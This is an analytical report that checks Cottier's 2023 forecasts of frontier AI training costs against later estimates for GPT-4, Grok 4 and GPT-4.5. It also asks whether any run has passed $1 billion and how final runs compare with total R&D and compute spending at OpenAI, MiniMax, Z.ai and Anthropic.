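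Cottier cut his starting rate of 0.39 by 25%, to 0.3, for his independent impression. For his all-things-considered view he cut it by 50%, to 0.2, because he deferred more strongly to Cotra. He said he chose the size of both cuts by intuition. The top-ten rule later gave a historical rate of 0.38, almost the same as his starting rate. That doesn't prove the cuts wrong, because the reduced rates were meant to describe the whole period until transformative AI. Cottier expected growth to exceed 0.3 at some point in that period, once AI had clearly begun to affect the economy.

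Cottier raised the starting costs. Extending the overall trend from Minerva gives about $60 million for the beginning of 2025. Based on his own analysis of the errors, Cottier believed that Method 1 estimates were half the true cost, and after considering other people's estimates, he believed they were a quarter of it. These corrections give $120 million and $240 million. His figures of $200 million and $380 million are higher still, probably because they are averages over very lopsided ranges, in which a few high values pull up the mean.

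The plain formula gives about 2035 and 2039 for the two judgement-based forecasts, each a year earlier than the published date. Cottier suspected that the simulation software caused the difference. To calculate the intervals, he put only the highest and lowest growth rates into the model, because using the full range of rates had produced nonsensical results. He noted that the intervals may therefore be too wide.

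In February 2023, soon after publication, Cottier removed extrapolations from the report's plots so that they would not look like reliable predictions. In the summary, he replaced his best guess about future growth with estimates of when spending would reach a threshold under different assumptions. He also cautioned one reader that extending the historical trend did not represent his overall view of what would happen.

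### When a training run would cost $1 billion

The 2023 report doesn't say when a run would first cost $1 billion. The dates below are a new calculation, not Cottier's, which puts $1 billion and $10 billion into his formula in place of $233 billion:

| Basis | $1 billion | $10 billion | Cost at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | 2027.6 | 2029.6 | $15 billion |
| Large-scale trend | 2035 | 2040 | $0.1 billion |
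| Independent impression | 2027.3 | 2030.7 | $6 billion |
| All-things-considered view | 2027.1 | 2032.1 | $4 billion |

Three of the four dates for $1 billion are in 2027, within about six months of each other. Cottier's two judgement-based forecasts start several times higher than the trend for all systems but grow more slowly. The three lines happen to cross near the end of 2027, at around $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, so they give similar dates for any threshold close to that amount. They soon diverge, and by the start of 2030 the highest is about four times the lowest.

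The forecasts are imprecise despite this agreement. Cottier's 90% interval for the starting cost in the all-things-considered view runs from $55 million to $1.5 billion. At 0.2 OOMs per year, the lower figure grows to $1 billion in 2031, while the upper figure already exceeds it in 2025. The large-scale trend from Minerva's uncorrected cost reaches $1 billion eight years later than the other three forecasts.

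In the first version of their paper, published in May 2024, Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They started from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, whose final training run they estimated at $40 million in hardware and energy. At 2.4× per year, that cost would take about 3.7 years to grow 25-fold to a billion dollars. In the revised version, they therefore put the first publicly announced billion-dollar model at the start of 2027.

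GPT-4's $40 million cost is over five times what the 2023 trend for all systems would have predicted for March 2023, but the 2024 growth rate is lower, so the two trend lines again reach $1 billion at nearly the same time. At the ends of the growth rate's 90% interval, 2.9× and 2.0× per year, the date would be early 2026 and late 2027, respectively. Cottier and colleagues thought their cost estimates might be too low. If GPT-4 had cost twice as much, a billion-dollar run would come about nine months sooner.

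## What frontier developers have spent since

### Three prices for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, six weeks after Cottier's report. People quote three figures for its cost: $40 million, more than $100 million and $800 million.

Cottier and colleagues estimated both the lowest and the highest figures. The lowest, $40 million, is the amortized cost of the final training run, including electricity. The highest, $800 million, is the cost of acquiring the hardware, about 20 times as much.

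The middle figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it was more than that. He didn't say what the figure included. If he meant the final run alone, the $40 million estimate is at least 2.5 times too low, which is still within its 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times.

If Altman meant the whole project, the figures are consistent. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for all of GPT-4's development, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $90 million. Across the four models they studied this way, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the development cost, and most of the rest was staff pay. Those shares imply that GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million in total.

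GPT-4 also shows that Cottier was wrong to think Minerva was probably the most expensive training run of 2022, even counting undisclosed ones. According to the system card OpenAI published with it, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, five months before Cottier's report came out.

The $40 million for GPT-4 isn't directly comparable with Cottier's $3.27 million for Minerva, because the later method includes servers, networking and electricity. However, Minerva is Google's PaLM with some extra training on mathematics, and the later method gives about $3 million for PaLM. On the same basis, GPT-4 cost more than ten times as much as Minerva. The forecasts that used Minerva's cost as their starting point for mid-2022 therefore began roughly an order of magnitude too low.

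### Grok 4 and the forecasts for 2025

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, can be used to test those forecasts. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100, the data-center GPU that followed the A100. That equals 100,000 chips running for about 102 days.

Epoch AI priced these hours in two ways. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100 per hour, they cost about $490 million. Adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490 million. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of this, at an assumed $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

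In the 2024 paper, cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those based on amortized hardware and energy. For Grok 4 the two methods agree, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimate. The number of chip-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about Grok 3, the previous model, and from xAI's often vague public statements about how much it had scaled up.

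Cottier's forecasts are in 2020 dollars, while the Grok 4 estimate uses recent prices and doesn't state a dollar year. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and mid-2025, so Grok 4 cost about $390 million in 2020 dollars. The table compares this with the cost of the most expensive run in mid-2025 under each of Cottier's scenarios:

| Scenario | Forecast for mid-2025 | Grok 4's cost as a multiple of the forecast |
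|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems, from Minerva | $96 million | 4.1× |
| Large-scale trend, from Minerva | $13 million | 30× |
| Independent impression | $280 million | 1.4× |
| All-things-considered view | $480 million | 0.8× |

The all-things-considered view came closest. It is also the fairest comparison with the Grok 4 estimate, because its starting cost includes rough corrections for electricity, other data-center hardware and cloud providers' profits, all of which that estimate covers in some form. The first two scenarios count only the price of the GPUs.

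This success is weak evidence for the forecast. Cottier's 90% interval for the starting cost was so wide that, by mid-2025, any cost from about $70 million to $1.9 billion would have fallen within it. The forecast also began in 2025, so its growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year had only six months to take effect. Grok 4 therefore tests the starting cost but provides almost no evidence about the growth rate.

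The first two scenarios are a better test of growth because they cover three years. Multiplying the forecast for all systems by four, the correction Cottier thought Method 1 needed, gives $385 million, almost exactly what Grok 4 cost. The same correction raises the large-scale forecast to only $52 million, less than a seventh of Grok 4's cost. The different price basis therefore explains most of the error in the trend for all systems, but the large-scale growth rate is too low even after the correction.

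All of this assumes that Grok 4 was the most expensive run up to that point. The main known alternative is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges (63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million, somewhat below Grok 4's $490 million. Either cost would be well below the $1 billion that Cotra assumed for 2025.

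### Has any run cost more than $1 billion?

Public data doesn't establish how much frontier developers have spent since the report. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record training cost over time among models in Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. That suggests around $400 million in 2023 dollars, close to what Grok 4 had cost a year earlier.

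It seems more likely that the database lacks cost estimates for the largest recent runs than that the record barely moved for a year. The chart covers only models whose cost Epoch AI has estimated, and Poleg warns that the record may change as Epoch adds more estimates. Meanwhile, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

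Developers have enough hardware for a billion-dollar run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, using all of it would cost $72 million a day, so a run would reach $1 billion in two weeks. Developers also have the money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion.

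Extrapolation also suggests that a billion-dollar run has likely happened by now. If the cost of the largest run has grown from Grok 4's $490 million at 2.4× per year, the rate in the 2024 paper, it passed $1 billion around May 2026. But this evidence doesn't identify a particular model, and neither a developer's disclosure nor Epoch AI's charted estimates confirm a run above $1 billion.

In an April 2024 interview on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that training runs costing close to $1 billion were already under way. Cottier and colleagues summarised him as expecting developers to spend that much on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the next two years, and noted that this was ahead of their own trend.

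Later estimates for OpenAI don't support Amodei's figure for 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that about $500 million of OpenAI's spending that year went to all its final training runs combined. GPT-4.5 alone could have cost $1.2 billion only if the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price were all at the high end of Epoch AI's ranges.

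Anthropic was a much smaller buyer at the time. It spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a billion-dollar run in 2024 would have cost more than twice that. Amodei may have had another company in mind, or a broader measure of cost that included experiments. For the final run alone, his figure looks about twice the best estimates for 2024.

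### Later estimates of growth

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that differ from the 2024 paper's 2.4× per year. The first comes from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, a short analysis by Cottier and Rahman (2024), and applies to the largest AI models. Doubling every eight months is growth of 2.8× (0.45 OOMs) per year, which is between the paper's 2.4× for all frontier models and its 3.0× for those trained without Google's TPUs.

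Epoch AI's trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a second, higher rate of growth in training costs, 3.5× per year (about 0.54 OOMs). The page doesn't list the models or starting year behind this figure, but its other numbers suggest that it describes frontier language models. Their training compute grew by 5× per year from 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49× per year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4× per year.

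The three rates cover different models and periods, so they don't prove that growth has sped up. Language models have been one of the fastest-growing kinds of AI system, and a trend that starts in 2020 leaves out AlphaGo Zero, whose high cost in 2017 flattened the earlier trends.

The estimated cost of the final training run rose about twelvefold between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, or 2.9× per year. This rough check uses only two models and doesn't adjust for inflation, but it agrees well with an eight-month doubling time.

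All these rates are far above the 0.2 OOMs per year (1.6×) in Cottier's all-things-considered view. That rate is an average over the whole period until transformative AI, so the slowdown could still come. But if costs grow faster than average for several years, they must later grow more slowly than average, or they will reach $233 billion well before 2040.

### The final run's share of development

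The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a developer spends. Most of the computing that companies use to develop models goes to other work, such as smaller experiments, generating training data, and training models they never release. Epoch AI calls all of this computing, including the final run, "R&D compute."

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with R&D compute at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

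| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each company, the researchers matched a period of spending with the models released about one quarter later, because developers pay for training before release. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation used and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. For the two Chinese companies, they assumed that most training ran at 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed. Cottier's 2023 figure of 35% is at the top of that range.

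OpenAI's total is partly an estimate. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. According to Epoch AI, press reports on these documents gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion as one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. If the cost was spread over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%.

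MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video-generation model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its final training run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind the Hailuo models.

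The researchers had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

A share of 10% is compatible with the 2024 paper's assumption that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run. The paper counted only the work toward one model, while R&D compute also includes basic research and projects that never lead to a release. The shares also measure money, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of the cost.

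These company-wide figures exist only for recent years, so they can't show whether the final run's share has fallen since 2023. They do show how much Cottier's measure leaves out. In 2024, OpenAI's R&D compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. That multiple is at the top of the range Cotra had guessed for a whole project, even without salaries.

### Why total compute bills are not training costs

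Anthropic's spending has grown even faster than the cost of training runs. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown 4× per year and OpenAI's 3×.

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms. That was more than in the first two quarters combined, and it brought the total for the first nine months to $18.808 billion. It was also more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts at $17.5 billion. The figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which the company amended on 2 November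 2026 to add third-quarter results.

Part of the jump reflects higher prices. In its prospectus, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic attributes its operating loss for the quarter mainly to two items. The larger is $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than similar computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's computing bill has therefore probably grown faster than the amount of computation it buys.

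Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about half of the commitments fall due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, and the capacity will serve customers as well as train models. The total is therefore not comparable to the $233 billion that Cottier used as a limit for a single training run, though it is nearly four times as large.

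These totals can't be read as training costs, mainly because they include spending on inference, which grows with a company's sales even if the company trains nothing new. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Both estimates rely on press reports of the company's finances, and the second assumes that the whole cost of serving customers, 60% of revenue, was for computing.

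The 2025 split may not hold for 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose only 4.3-fold, to $18.8 billion. If inference still cost 60% of revenue, it would have cost about $20 billion, more than all of that spending. Inference must therefore have fallen as a share of revenue, but its share of computing and infrastructure spending can't be calculated from these totals.

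That unknown share greatly affects any estimate of training costs. Suppose that Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2024, spends 10% of its R&D compute on final runs. All the final runs in those nine months would then have cost about $1.1 billion if R&D still made up 60% of the bill, as in 2025, but less than $0.4 billion if it made up only 20%.
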